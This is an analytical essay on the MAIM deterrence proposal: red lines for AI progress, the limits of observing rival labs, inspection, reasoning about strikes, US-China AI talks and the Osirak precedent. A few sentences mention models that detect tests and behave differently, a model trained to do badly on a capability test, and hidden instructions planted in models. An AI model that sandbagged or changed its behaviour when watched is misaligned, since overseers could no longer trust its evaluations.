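Hendrycks's main example of a red line is an intelligence recursion run by thousands of AIs. In a post that MIRI quotes, he says it "would likely take months and be discernible and disruptable through sabotage". Hendrycks and Khoja write that most projections put months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. A recursion on that scale would use many chips, and if a company took them from paying customers, the change would probably be visible in its prices and service.

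MIRI replies that this is about as late as anyone could react. Its essay borrows the term "breakout" from nuclear arms control, where it means moving from permitted activity to a weapon. An AI that writes software on its own is acceptable, but it might soon afterward write a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal. A rival would have to notice the change and respond almost at once. The developer could also use salami slicing, advancing in steps too small to justify a response individually.

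Moving the line back to the point where a model becomes able to do AI research would catch nearly every new leading model, because a model trained to be better at programming will usually be better at AI research too. Developers also can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. They keep improving models after training, with better tools and further tuning, so a model that tested below the line in March might be above it in June.

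Events have made the recursion line harder to use. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere in late 2025. Seventeen described a gradual progression in which AI speeds up human researchers, then handles parts of a project, and finally runs whole research cycles. One company researcher objected to the idea that automated research hasn't started yet and will begin when somebody gets it working. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading labs and doing a growing share of their research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says this is arguably the early stage of an intelligence explosion.

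Hendrycks and Khoja count only fully autonomous research as a recursion, so a company could let AI do nearly all the work and stay within the limit by keeping a dozen people to approve experiments. One professor told Field and colleagues that companies would try to remove those people once they became the bottleneck. An outside observer would see no change when they left.

A gradual transition gives a rival longer to notice what is happening, as Delaney points out, but the rival still needs a way to decide when to act. A government could name a measurable threshold, such as a score on a test of research ability, but a forecaster in the interviews warned that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger people are worried about. A developer could also stay below the threshold by training its model to do badly on the test.

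### What outsiders can and cannot see

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) describes four obstacles to watching a rival: poor indicators of progress, sudden breakthroughs, work spread over many laboratories, and the danger that spying will raise tensions.

Chips, data centers and total compute are the easiest things to count. Arnold thinks that algorithms, model designs and more efficient use of data, which can't be photographed, may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost far less than its American competitors, and senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. The United States could also overestimate the threat, by concluding that China was racing to superintelligence when it was stockpiling chips for a nationwide cloud service.

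Satellites can measure a site's buildings and cooling equipment, and infrared images can show whether the site is running. An agency can learn more from the site's electricity use if it can measure that use closely. In a large training run, thousands of chips pause together to exchange results, so the site's power draw jumps up and down. The power draw of a consumer service instead rises and falls with the hours when people are awake. Operators can use batteries to smooth out both patterns. The power draw of many copies of a model working in an intelligence recursion might also look like that of a popular service with customers in every time zone.

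Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy work at OpenAI, reaches a similar conclusion in an essay in Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He doubts that outside signals alone can distinguish civilian from military computing, or authorized work from unauthorized. These signals also may not show who is using a site, since a company can rent chips in another country.

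CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* suggests China could also hide large clusters in places that already use a lot of power, such as aluminum smelters or industrial parks near hydroelectric dams. This would disguise the electricity use but not the cooling equipment. CSIS thinks the United States might learn of major Chinese advances one to two years late. It doesn't explain how it reached that estimate, but even if the delay were half as long, a recursion lasting a few months could finish before Washington knew it had begun.

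Arnold worries that AI may advance in bursts too fast for spies and analysts to follow. The main answer to this is Hendrycks and Khoja's estimate of months to years. But nobody has observed the process they are forecasting, and a government can't know in advance whether its rival's breakthrough will follow the forecast.

The number of laboratories makes monitoring harder. Arnold counts at least a dozen in the United States developing leading models, many with several sites. Companies also withhold information that a rival would want. Half of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. If companies did this, a rival that judged progress by the products on sale would underestimate it.

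The surest way to learn what a site is computing is to steal messages, code or records of experiments. This is probably easier for Chinese agencies than for American ones, because security at American companies has been lax and Chinese companies work closely with a government that has few limits on surveillance. China may therefore learn a great deal about American projects, but its conventional missiles can't reach them. The United States could strike Chinese data centers but might not know which ones matter.

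Espionage also looks hostile to the rival being spied on. Documents that show how close the rival is to superintelligence would also help a thief get there first, so the rival can't tell monitoring from theft. It may respond by tightening secrecy or planting documents that understate its progress. A government that wanted to justify a strike with stolen evidence would have to reveal how it got the evidence, or ask the world to trust intelligence agencies that have been badly wrong before, as they were about Iraq's weapons.

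Even with a stolen copy of the model, a government could not be sure when to strike. Rendall and colleagues describe current measurements of AI abilities as imprecise and often wrong. They also note that leading models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that all this applies to any race for superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They are right, and rivals without a doctrine might also panic. But a government that has promised to attack under certain conditions has to decide whether those conditions hold. If it decides wrongly, it will either strike a harmless project or fail to carry out its threat.

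### Why the best evidence comes too late

A strike gains more time the further a project is from completion, but the evidence gets better as the project nears its end. Years before completion, a government sees factories, construction sites and optimistic statements by executives, all of which are consistent with an ordinary commercial boom. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers at that stage to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They find it hard to imagine either power going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless activity, but think war is more likely if the rival's AI is evidently in an intelligence explosion.

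Climbing the escalation ladder also takes time. Suppose a recursion would take six months to produce superintelligence. If analysts need two months to notice it and two more to rule out innocent explanations, and leaders then spend a month on warnings and cyberattacks, they have one month left for a strike. If the recursion takes only three months, it will end before the analysts finish. A government could skip the warnings and cyberattacks, but it would then be taking its most dangerous option while its evidence was still at its least certain.

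Arnold argues that leaders in this position would feel pressure to attack. If they wait for better information, they may lose everything, whereas retaliation might be bearable. Each side knows that the other is making the same calculation, and may strike early because it expects to be struck. Michael Mazarr of RAND and two colleagues have called the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

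In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that the critical moment exists. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and in some fields long before others. No single advance would then let one country dominate, so a government could wait with little risk. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs and invest in better intelligence to calm suspicions. This is sensible if progress stays gradual, but it would be a poor defense against the sudden jump that Hendrycks and his coauthors fear. Leaders would have to choose a policy before they knew whether progress would be gradual or sudden.

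### Deterring without a precise red line

Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested this by taking down the power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Nobody has specified what a jet must do before NATO shoots it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it were sure that NATO would never fire.

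These examples show that a vague threat can restrain someone, although other reasons might also explain why nobody has attacked the American grid. But in both examples the forbidden act is recognizably hostile, whereas companies do AI research every day. A developer that doesn't know which experiment would provoke a strike may assume that none will. Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that laws often use undefined words such as "reasonable". But a court hears both sides before it applies such a word, and the accused can appeal. Ambiguity may help a government frighten its rival, but it doesn't help the government decide whether a particular intelligence report justifies a strike.

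Hendrycks and Khoja argue that early sabotage could also show a rival what the saboteur will not tolerate, and that the rival's reaction could reveal its intentions. Delaney expects cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage to leave time for a settlement.

Sabotage has to be recognizable to send a message, but covert sabotage works best when the victim blames bad luck. The attacker would therefore need to admit responsibility, at least privately, and give up some of the deniability that made the attack safe. The victim's reaction may also be ambiguous, because any government whose laboratories had just been attacked would tighten security, whether or not it was racing to superintelligence. The added security would then make the attacker's next judgment harder.

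### Inspection and verification

Inspections could replace much of this guesswork. "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes inspection by AI systems and ways to verify where chips are. Brundage describes another method, compute accounting, which relies on the limit on how many calculations a chip can do per second. If a developer shows how it used most of its capacity, inspectors need to worry only about the rest, which he calls "dark compute".

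The remainder can still be large. At Colossus 2, the biggest site on Epoch AI's list, 5% of capacity equals about 74,000 Nvidia H100s, nearly as many as Huawei's entire data center at Horinger. Inspectors would also have to check that the developer's account of the explained work was true. Brundage suggests combining software inspection with special hardware that could confirm certain facts about a model without revealing the rest.

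In the same Perry World House collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that inspection of leading models won't work. Governments could accept inspections of nuclear power plants because an inspector there learns little about a country's army. But an inspector who examined an AI system closely enough to verify its purpose might see algorithms, training data and plans for using it that would be valuable to a competitor or an enemy. They call this the "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses look alike and checking one exposes the other.

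AI inspectors that report only violations might get around the problem, but both governments would have to trust them, and it's unclear who should build them or whether the other side could tamper with them. Brundage thinks methods that leak less information would be easier to accept, but notes that past arms control agreements took years of research and negotiation. Arnold objects that MAIM shouldn't rely on tools that might not exist until after the danger has passed.

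### Can the threat obtain its own evidence?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspection. MIRI calls this circular. A rival will admit inspectors only if the threat is already credible, but the threat is credible only if the state making it can identify dangerous projects, which supposedly requires inspection.

The problem isn't entirely circular, because satellites and spies provide some evidence without anybody's permission. A government can also threaten to respond to a refusal of access, which it can easily observe, rather than to the research itself. For instance, it might demand access to one suspicious site and disrupt that site's network if the rival refused. This could work on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, since a government needs less certainty to launch a cyberattack than to fire missiles.

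For a missile strike, MIRI's objection is much stronger. A government might refuse inspection for the ordinary reasons Vaynman and Volpe give, so a refusal proves little about what is inside the building. The threatening state would have to either bomb a site it couldn't show was dangerous or, as MIRI suggests, threaten assets unrelated to dangerous AI, which is closer to blackmail. MIRI adds that any transparency won this way would need careful checking, since the rival would have a strong incentive to cheat.

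Hendrycks and Khoja also expect rivals to prefer mutual visibility to an all-out race, and this preference may be the better route to inspection. Two governments that fear a surprise can both gain by opening their data centers, even if neither believes the other would bomb them. In that case, the missiles would do little to secure the agreement, and their purpose would be to enforce it.

### Earlier and more visible red lines

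MIRI would prefer to set the threshold well before automated research, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centers. This table compares the possible thresholds.

| Red line | How an outsider would detect a crossing | Time left to respond | Harmless activity it would also catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chip production | Watching a few factories and their suppliers | Years | Making chips for phones, cars and medical devices |
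| Concentration of compute | Satellite images, power connections, chip purchases | Months to years | Consumer AI services and other commercial computing |
| A model's ability to do AI research | Tests, public releases, espionage | Uncertain | Almost every new leading model |
| Intelligence recursion | Espionage or inspection | Disputed, from days to years | Very little |

Setting the threshold for a strike earlier in AI development makes the facts easier to establish. Two governments could agree that a site holds a million chips even if they disagreed about its purpose. But the attacker would still have to explain why a million chips justify an attack, and the evidence that they do is weakest at this early stage. MIRI accepts that its approach would delay some of AI's benefits.

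Governments would also have to choose the level of a compute limit. Several American companies would already exceed a limit set below the size of today's largest sites, and they would probably exceed a higher one within a year or two. Developers could stay under the limit by spreading their chips across more sites. Better software would let them do more with the same chips, so the limit would have to keep falling, as Yudkowsky proposed in 2023.

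Prior agreement on standards would help a government decide when to strike more than the choice of threshold would. Brundage distinguishes a preemptive strike, which happens partly because nobody has set any standards, from a coalition's threat to enforce standards that states have already defined. If a government secretly built a data center larger than a limit it had accepted, that would be much stronger evidence of its intentions than a commercial project that broke no rule.

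An agreed limit on compute might still come too late. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that once AI can automate AI research, the time to breakout may be very short even with limited compute. Countries might then have to delete their most capable systems. Inspectors can count the chips in a building, but they could not prove that nobody had kept a copy of a model's weights, which fit on a few disks.

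## Would a government carry out the threat against a nuclear-armed rival?

Even if a rival had plainly broken an agreed limit, a government's leaders would still have to order the strike. A credible threat requires both capability and will. The United States has conventional missiles that can reach Chinese data centers, whereas China would struggle to hit most American ones. Will is harder to assess because it depends on what a few leaders would decide in a crisis with little precedent, against a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. It also matters long before any crisis, because a developer who expects the other side's leaders not to strike has little reason to slow down.

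### The choice as an inequality

Against a nuclear power, most of the expected cost of a strike is the danger of a major war. Let a be the chance that the rival comes to dominate the attacker's country if nobody strikes, and b the chance after a strike. Let L be the loss from domination, w the chance that the strike starts a major war, and W the loss from that war. Striking pays only if

(a − b) × L > w × W

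In an example with invented numbers, a government thinks a strike would cut the chance of domination from 50% to 35%, and that a major war would be twice as bad as domination. The left side is then 0.15L and the right side is 2wL, so striking is worthwhile only if the chance of war is below 7.5%. The table shows how this limit changes with the assumptions.

| Cut in the chance of domination | War as bad as domination | War twice as bad | War ten times as bad |
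|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percentage points | 30% | 15% | 3% |
| 15 percentage points | 15% | 7.5% | 1.5% |
| 5 percentage points | 5% | 2.5% | 0.5% |

Nobody can measure these quantities, but the table shows what leaders would disagree about. Chinese leaders who expected to lose power, and perhaps their lives, might consider domination as bad as war. Most voters in a democracy would probably consider war much worse. Delaney argues that the American public cares little about gaining a decisive advantage over China but would care a lot about avoiding a nuclear war.

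The relevant risk is the extra risk of war that the strike creates. If an unrestrained race already carried a 5% chance of war, and a strike removed that danger, the government in the example could accept a 12.5% chance of war from the strike itself. Hendrycks and Khoja use similar reasoning to argue that escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and take no cooperative measures, and that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war once it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their best models. They may be right about Russia, but a government can't undo a strike, and if it waits, the war it fears may never happen.

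These limits also depend on the cut in risk lasting. Most strikes would only delay the rival, and a delay prevents domination only if something useful happens in the meantime, such as a treaty or the attacker catching up. If that happens a third of the time, the cut in the example shrinks from 15 percentage points to five, and striking is worthwhile only if the chance of war is below 2.5%.

A failed strike could also make domination worse, since a rival that went on to win would remember the attack. If it treated the loser 30% worse as a result, the gain from a strike with a lasting effect would fall from 0.15L to 0.5L − (0.35 × 1.3L), or 0.045L, and the highest acceptable chance of war would be 2.25%.

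### How the victim might respond

Conventional attacks on countries with nuclear weapons don't always lead to nuclear war. In May 2025 India fired missiles at what it called militant camps in Pakistan, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-run Kashmir. Within four days the two countries had attacked each other's air bases and agreed to a ceasefire. In 2024 and 2025 Iran fired ballistic missiles at Israel, which almost certainly has nuclear weapons. These cases could give some encouragement to a government that hoped to get away with bombing one remote data center.

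The comparison with India and Pakistan has limits. Each could claim success and stop because neither had destroyed anything the other considered vital to its future. A country that believed superintelligence would determine the course of the century might be less willing to stop after losing its leading project. Delaney adds that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so the victim may see an attack as more hostile than the attacker intended.

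One strike is also unlikely to be enough. An attacker who wanted a long delay would have to keep hitting the rival's new compute, and each attack could escalate the war. If each attack carried a 3% chance of major war, independently of the others, a year of monthly attacks would carry a 31% chance. That is more than the government in the example could accept under any of the assumptions in the table.

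An attacker could lower the risk of escalation by limiting its own AI program. Delaney expects the United States to escalate if China sabotages American AI while building up its own. But if China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own program in exchange for American ones, and Washington would find a mutual slowdown easier to accept. American leaders could even present the slowdown as their own decision, made for safety reasons. This is the most plausible way for a strike to end in a settlement, but the attacker would have to give up the race just after improving its chances of winning it.

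A strike on a data center adds the least risk of war when the countries involved are already fighting. Delaney notes that attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already at war over Taiwan. Iran was already at war when it hit Amazon's data centers. A kinetic strike on a Chinese or American data center is therefore most likely during a war that began for some other reason, when it could no longer deter a peacetime race.

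The danger of war might also make MAIM more credible, since it threatens both sides. A country could be deterred from racing without being sure that its rival would strike. If it thought there was a 20% chance of a strike, and a 10% chance that a strike would lead to major war, then racing would carry a 2% chance of major war. A cautious government might refuse to run that risk for an advantage it didn't need. The economist Thomas Schelling called this sort of danger "the threat that leaves something to chance". It is a reasonable basis for deterrence, but the country would then be deterred mainly by the prospect of war, with the loss of a data center a minor part of the threat.

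### The critics' doubts about will

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assess MAIM as a policy of preventive sabotage in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published in March 2025, the same month as the proposal. They call the threat "unilateral and coercive" and warn that poor intelligence about a rival's progress could lead a state to attack too soon. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that Rehman and his colleagues mistake self-defense for aggression. They argue that a bid for total dominance is itself unilateral and coercive and could count as an act of war, so sabotage in response can be proportionate.

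That argument might help a leader justify a strike at home and to allies. It does much less to reduce the chance of war, which depends on how the targeted state sees the strike. Hendrycks and Khoja also observe that most leading AI companies are planning for an intelligence recursion. If pursuing dominance through a recursion is an act of war, many private firms, mostly in the United States, are preparing for an act of war. The US government would be unlikely to accept that description of its own industry.

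They expect attitudes to change, pointing out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, yet governments later built their defense policy around it. Delaney makes the same comparison and notes that bombing a rival's civilian AI projects is currently far outside the accepted rules of international conduct. But nuclear deterrence became respectable after two cities had been destroyed and more than one country had the bomb. If leaders need a comparable demonstration before they take superintelligence seriously, that demonstration may come too late for a strike to prevent anything.

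Wildeford and Delaney doubted that governments would have the foresight to act in time, as did David Abecassis, who wrote the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay on MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI, and military hackers need little to prepare attacks on the rival's data centers. Both, they say, do this sort of work even when the stakes are low. They add that many American national security analysts already understand the argument and Chinese analysts are probably just as alert.

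This is a good answer for espionage and cyberattacks, which agencies can prepare without the president having to believe in superintelligence. It doesn't apply to missile strikes, because bombing a nuclear power isn't routine work for any air force. The head of government would have to make that decision, which would mean accepting an argument about AI research that many experts dispute and risking nuclear retaliation because of it.

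Abecassis's other objection, that a threat of mere delay has to grow into a threat of punishment, also bears on whether a government would follow through. Each addition, such as attacks on ports, banks or military bases, makes the threat more frightening but also more dangerous to carry out, and therefore harder to believe.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that once a rival had shown its intentions by hardening its projects and ignoring the milder attacks, other states could "justifiably consider sober next steps". They don't say what the steps would be. Since the milder attacks would already have failed, the remaining options seem to be kinetic strikes, punishment or giving up. The reply also doesn't settle whether a government would be willing to carry out the threat, which matters most at this point.

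A published doctrine could still affect a leader's choice in two ways. If both sides had discussed the escalation ladder beforehand, the victim might recognize a strike on one data center as limited, which would lower the chance of war. If a leader had publicly promised to strike, doing nothing would weaken their other threats. That would make MAIM more credible, because the leader would find it harder to back down, even from a mistaken strike.

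### What Delaney's estimate covers

Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China would fear disempowerment, a 60% chance that it would attack and a 60% chance that the United States would back down, which multiply to about 25%. That figure covers any attacks that delay American AI by six months or more, not just missile strikes.

The same numbers also imply about a 17% chance of a worse outcome. They put the chance that China fears disempowerment and delivers an effective attack at 42%, and the chance that the United States then does not back down at 40%. That outcome could range from continued American AI research to a world war. The peaceful outcome, in which the United States backs down after an attack, is only one and a half times as likely.

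Converting the 42% into a probability of missile strikes requires an estimate of how often an effective Chinese campaign would include them. Delaney says only that the likelihood falls greatly as attacks become more severe. If, hypothetically, one campaign in ten included missiles, the chance would be about 4%. China's difficulty in reaching most American sites would lower that figure.

The premises also affect one another, as Delaney acknowledges. China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce American retaliation. The United States is less likely to race openly if it expects China to attack and expects to back down itself. Each government's choice therefore depends largely on its beliefs about the other's resolve, which could be badly wrong. According to Delaney, China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so American officials might take a real one for a bluff. He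 suggests that escalating gradually would show that China was serious. But it would also give the United States time to protect its data centers.

Whether the 25% estimate is welcome depends on how one ranks the possible outcomes. Delaney compares a future in which MAIM leads to nuclear war, one in which it produces a long joint slowdown, and one in which the United States races ahead without interference. The ranking depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much better or worse a future shared with China would be than one dominated by the United States. A person who thinks safety is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept some kinetic strikes to get one, while someone who thinks safety is probably achievable anyway would find the risk of war much harder to justify.

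### Whether better cybersecurity makes missiles more likely

One policy option Delaney includes for people who favor MAIM is that AI developers should not pursue security level five, the top of RAND's scale for protecting AI models. Developers at that level would aim to withstand the best-equipped intelligence agencies in the world. Delaney argues that a rival has less reason to escalate to kinetic strikes if it can see into a project and disrupt it with software.

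The invented numbers from before show how this could work. Suppose a cyberattack would cut the chance of domination by 10 percentage points and carry a 0.5% chance of war. If war is twice as bad as domination, the cyberattack's net value is 0.10L − 0.01L, or 0.09L, where L is the loss from domination. A missile strike that cuts the chance by 15 points is better than the cyberattack only if its risk of war is below 3%. But if the developer makes cyberattacks impossible, the missile strike is better than doing nothing at any risk below 7.5%. A leader who puts the risk at 5% would therefore choose a cyberattack if one were possible and a missile strike if not.

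A leader who puts the risk at 10% would never use missiles, however good the rival's cybersecurity, so strong security protects the project completely against that leader. The danger therefore comes from governments in the middle, which are willing to strike but would rather not. No outsider knows which governments are in that group, and a government's own leaders may not know either.

Weak security may also let the country that is behind keep stealing its rival's models. That country may then never fall far enough behind to need an attack, and this effect may matter more. Delaney lists it among the reasons China might not bother with sabotage, though he adds that a country short of chips could have trouble competing even with identical models. Theft, sabotage and reassurance all depend on the same openings in a company's network.

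Those openings also put others at risk. Security below the top level might keep out ordinary criminals while letting in a major intelligence agency, but companies can't set the level that precisely, and other hostile governments could get in too. Intruders could also plant hidden instructions in a model. Delaney points out that China could weaken American trust in American AI just by claiming to have planted them. That loss of trust might prevent a dangerous use of AI in war, but actual tampering could also make a hospital's or a power company's software fail.

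The argument that better cybersecurity leads a rival to escalate from cyberattacks to missile strikes is stronger for Chinese data centers than for American ones, because the United States has the missiles to use if a cyberattack fails and China mostly doesn't. Writers usually make the argument about American companies, however.

### A promise of severe retaliation

Delaney suggests that people who prefer an American lead to MAIM should instead want the United States to credibly promise severe retaliation for attacks on its AI projects. The promise would raise both the chance that a strike leads to war and the losses China would be certain to suffer if it struck. In the running example, if China expected to lose its own data centers worth 0.05L, the strike would be worthwhile only if the chance of war were below 5%, rather than 7.5%. If the promise also raised China's estimate of that chance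 from 4% to 10%, the strike would clearly not be worthwhile.

Whether China would believe the promise depends on what the United States threatened to do. A threat to retaliate in kind would be believable, because American forces could hit a comparable Chinese data center, and doing so would slow a competitor as well as punish it. A threat of nuclear retaliation for the loss of some buildings and chips would not be believable, because an American president would be inviting the destruction of American cities over property that the country could replace. A vague threat of "severe consequences" falls between the two, and China might test it with small, untraceable attacks.

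A threat to retaliate would work best against missile strikes, because a missile's origin is usually obvious. It would be less effective against malware or a suspicious fire at a substation, which are harder to trace. China might respond to the threat by investing more in covert sabotage, which would be better than missile strikes. But if the sabotage failed, China would still have the same reason to be afraid and fewer options left.

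The promise would also conflict with the TIME op-ed by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, which said the United States must make clear its position on destabilizing rival projects, as part of a framework in which any state's bid for supremacy risks sabotage. If Washington threatened to attack Chinese projects while promising war in response to attacks on its own, it would be claiming a right to superintelligence that it denied to everyone else. China could reasonably conclude that MAIM meant American dominance. For deterrence to be mutual, each side has to tolerate some attacks on its own projects, and politicians would find that very hard to say in public.

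### Making a strike unnecessary

A government could also try to reduce what its rival would gain by striking, for example by making the strike ineffective. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, to deter conflict over AI without interrupting its own progress. They drew inspiration from developments that stabilized the Cold War. Missile submarines were one such development, because a country whose weapons could survive a first attack didn't have to fire them in a hurry.

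This is nearly the reverse of MAIM, which depends on each side's projects remaining vulnerable. Resilience would help if both countries came to think they could survive finishing second. Frelinger and Mueller attribute the race to the expectation that the first state to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) would gain an overwhelming and enduring advantage. If that expectation persisted, a resilient American industry would look to China like a project that nobody could stop, and China would be tempted to act before the work was complete.

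The other method is reassurance. The United States could promise not to use superintelligence to overthrow the Chinese government. Political scientists would call this a commitment problem, because the promise matters only once the United States is powerful enough to break it without suffering for it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that American assurances would not reassure Russia. Delaney considers a technical solution, in which developers would train the AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a successor without that rule. He doubts that the United States would restrict itself that much. China would also need a way to check the training.

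A promise might still be worth something, because even the winner can lose a lot by using an advantage. Delaney distinguishes having enough power to defeat any opponent from having enough to do so while losing almost nothing. If the United States had only the first kind of power, it might prefer to put its resources into rapid growth and trade, especially if a few Chinese warheads could still reach American cities.

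Promises alone may not hold. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, Philip Root (2026) models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth in the model, but when the countries play only once, both choose sabotage.

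Missile strikes could make this a different game. The scores in the table below are invented, and higher is better. The lower two rows match the upper two, except that each country loses two points whenever either attacks, because of the danger of war.

| A government's choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back from covert sabotage | 3 | 0 |
| Use covert sabotage | 4 | 1 |
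| Hold back from missile strikes | 3 | −2 |
| Use missile strikes | 2 | −1 |

With covert sabotage, attacking always scores one point more than holding back. With missiles, a government does better to hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, and to attack if it expects an attack. Restraint can therefore last while each side trusts the other, but fear of an attack can be enough to end it. This makes the case for Mazarr's mutual promise not to attack AI programs stronger for missiles than for cyberattacks, because each government would still want to cheat on a promise about covert sabotage but would prefer to keep one about missiles if it expected its rival to do the same.

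### The CNAS report on preventing Chinese AGI

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a mainstream Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by Jacob Stokes that considers stopping a rival's AI by force. Stokes had worked on national security in the Obama White House. The report is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match humans at a wide variety of tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. Stokes assumes AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting when it will arrive, and asks what Washington and Beijing would do when both are pursuing it, when one is about to get it, when only one has it and when both do.

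None of the nine recommendations in the report's summary calls for bombing. The most relevant one is for officials to rehearse deciding when and how Washington would step in against a Chinese AGI project. Stokes also wants the government to find a technically sophisticated way to track progress toward AGI, prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first, and put AGI on the agenda in talks with China and with allies. The summary warns that a race to AGI, and AGI's possible arrival, could increase the risk of military conflict or disaster in several ways.

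The report treats strikes on data centers, including preventive ones, as an option to plan for. According to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, an article on the French technology site Developpez.com, Stokes describes them as the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. He is less worried about cyberattacks, which he wrote "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). At an online event on September 3, Stokes said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

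Most writing on MAIM is about a Chinese attack on a leading American project. Stokes considers the reverse, in which a surprise Chinese breakthrough leaves the United States behind. A conventional strike is physically easier for the United States than for China, but the surprise would leave American agencies little time to find the right target.

The report also gives a reason not to strike. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would have to turn it into wealth, military power or influence, and might fail. He adds that China's AI community does not share Silicon Valley's guiding aim of building AGI, and may never do so. If he is right on both points, a Chinese breakthrough would threaten the United States less than MAIM assumes, and a president should accept only a very small risk of war to prevent it.

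An exercise would therefore be useful. Officials would have to say how much a strike would reduce the danger, how China would respond and what evidence they would want, and they might discover that no president would give the order. The exercise would also be risky, because a rival that heard about it would have reason to expect an attack on its data centers.

### Reactions in China and the talks of late 2026

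The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) was typical of the headlines, which were blunter than the recommendations. The story reached China within a day. On September 4 the nationalist news site Guancha (观察者网), in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), reported that an American think tank had proposed attacking Chinese data centers and called the idea extremely reckless. It objected to justifying attacks on civilian infrastructure with a technology that doesn't yet exist, and said this would push technological competition straight toward a hot war. China.com's military channel (中华网, 2026) carried a nearly identical article the same day.

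The phrase in Guancha's headline seems to come from William Hartung, an American arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit. He had called it "the height of recklessness" to strike data centers over how China might someday use them, and warned of a shooting war between two nuclear powers. The Chinese articles therefore show how the Chinese public would probably hear about a strike, but not how Beijing would respond to one. If people believed that the United States had bombed civilian buildings because of a hypothetical machine, their leaders would find it harder not to respond.

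Other Chinese sources put more weight on risks that China and the United States share. A publication from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy accepts that no major power wants to fall behind in AI, but argues that instability in one country could spread to others through hacking, biological research or autonomous weapons. It calls for AI safety to be an important topic in high-level meetings between the two countries.

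The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed it in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. After another summit in September, the United States announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After the two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The Chinese account said that AI should always remain under human control.

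An incident channel could be a small, practical way to reduce the danger of war. If a training site failed mysteriously, officials could ask whether the other side was responsible before they retaliated, although a saboteur would have strong reason to lie. The channel would be less useful after a missile strike, when the victim would already know what had happened and would want to know whether more missiles were coming. The talks do not appear to have produced any promise by the two sides to leave each other's data centers alone, or any shared view of which AI projects would justify an attack.

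## What did Israel's 1981 strike on the Osirak reactor achieve?

On June 7, 1981, Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a French-built nuclear reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. Israel wanted to keep Iraq from building an atomic bomb. Supporters of preventive strikes have cited the raid ever since, and Yudkowsky used it as a precedent for bombing data centers. The raid's reputation rests on the belief that it delayed Iraq's bomb program by many years, which historians now dispute.

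### The reactor and Israel's fears

Iraq promised not to build nuclear weapons when it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but it was considering them by 1971. The political scientist Dan Reiter writes in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* that Iraq first asked France for a type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused and sold it a 70-megawatt research reactor that was much worse at making plutonium. France also sent about 12 kilograms of uranium fuel enriched to 93%, which is pure enough for a bomb.

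Iraq could have used Osirak to build a nuclear weapon in two ways. It could have put ordinary uranium in or around the reactor's core, where some of it would turn into plutonium, or used the reactor's enriched fuel in the weapon itself.

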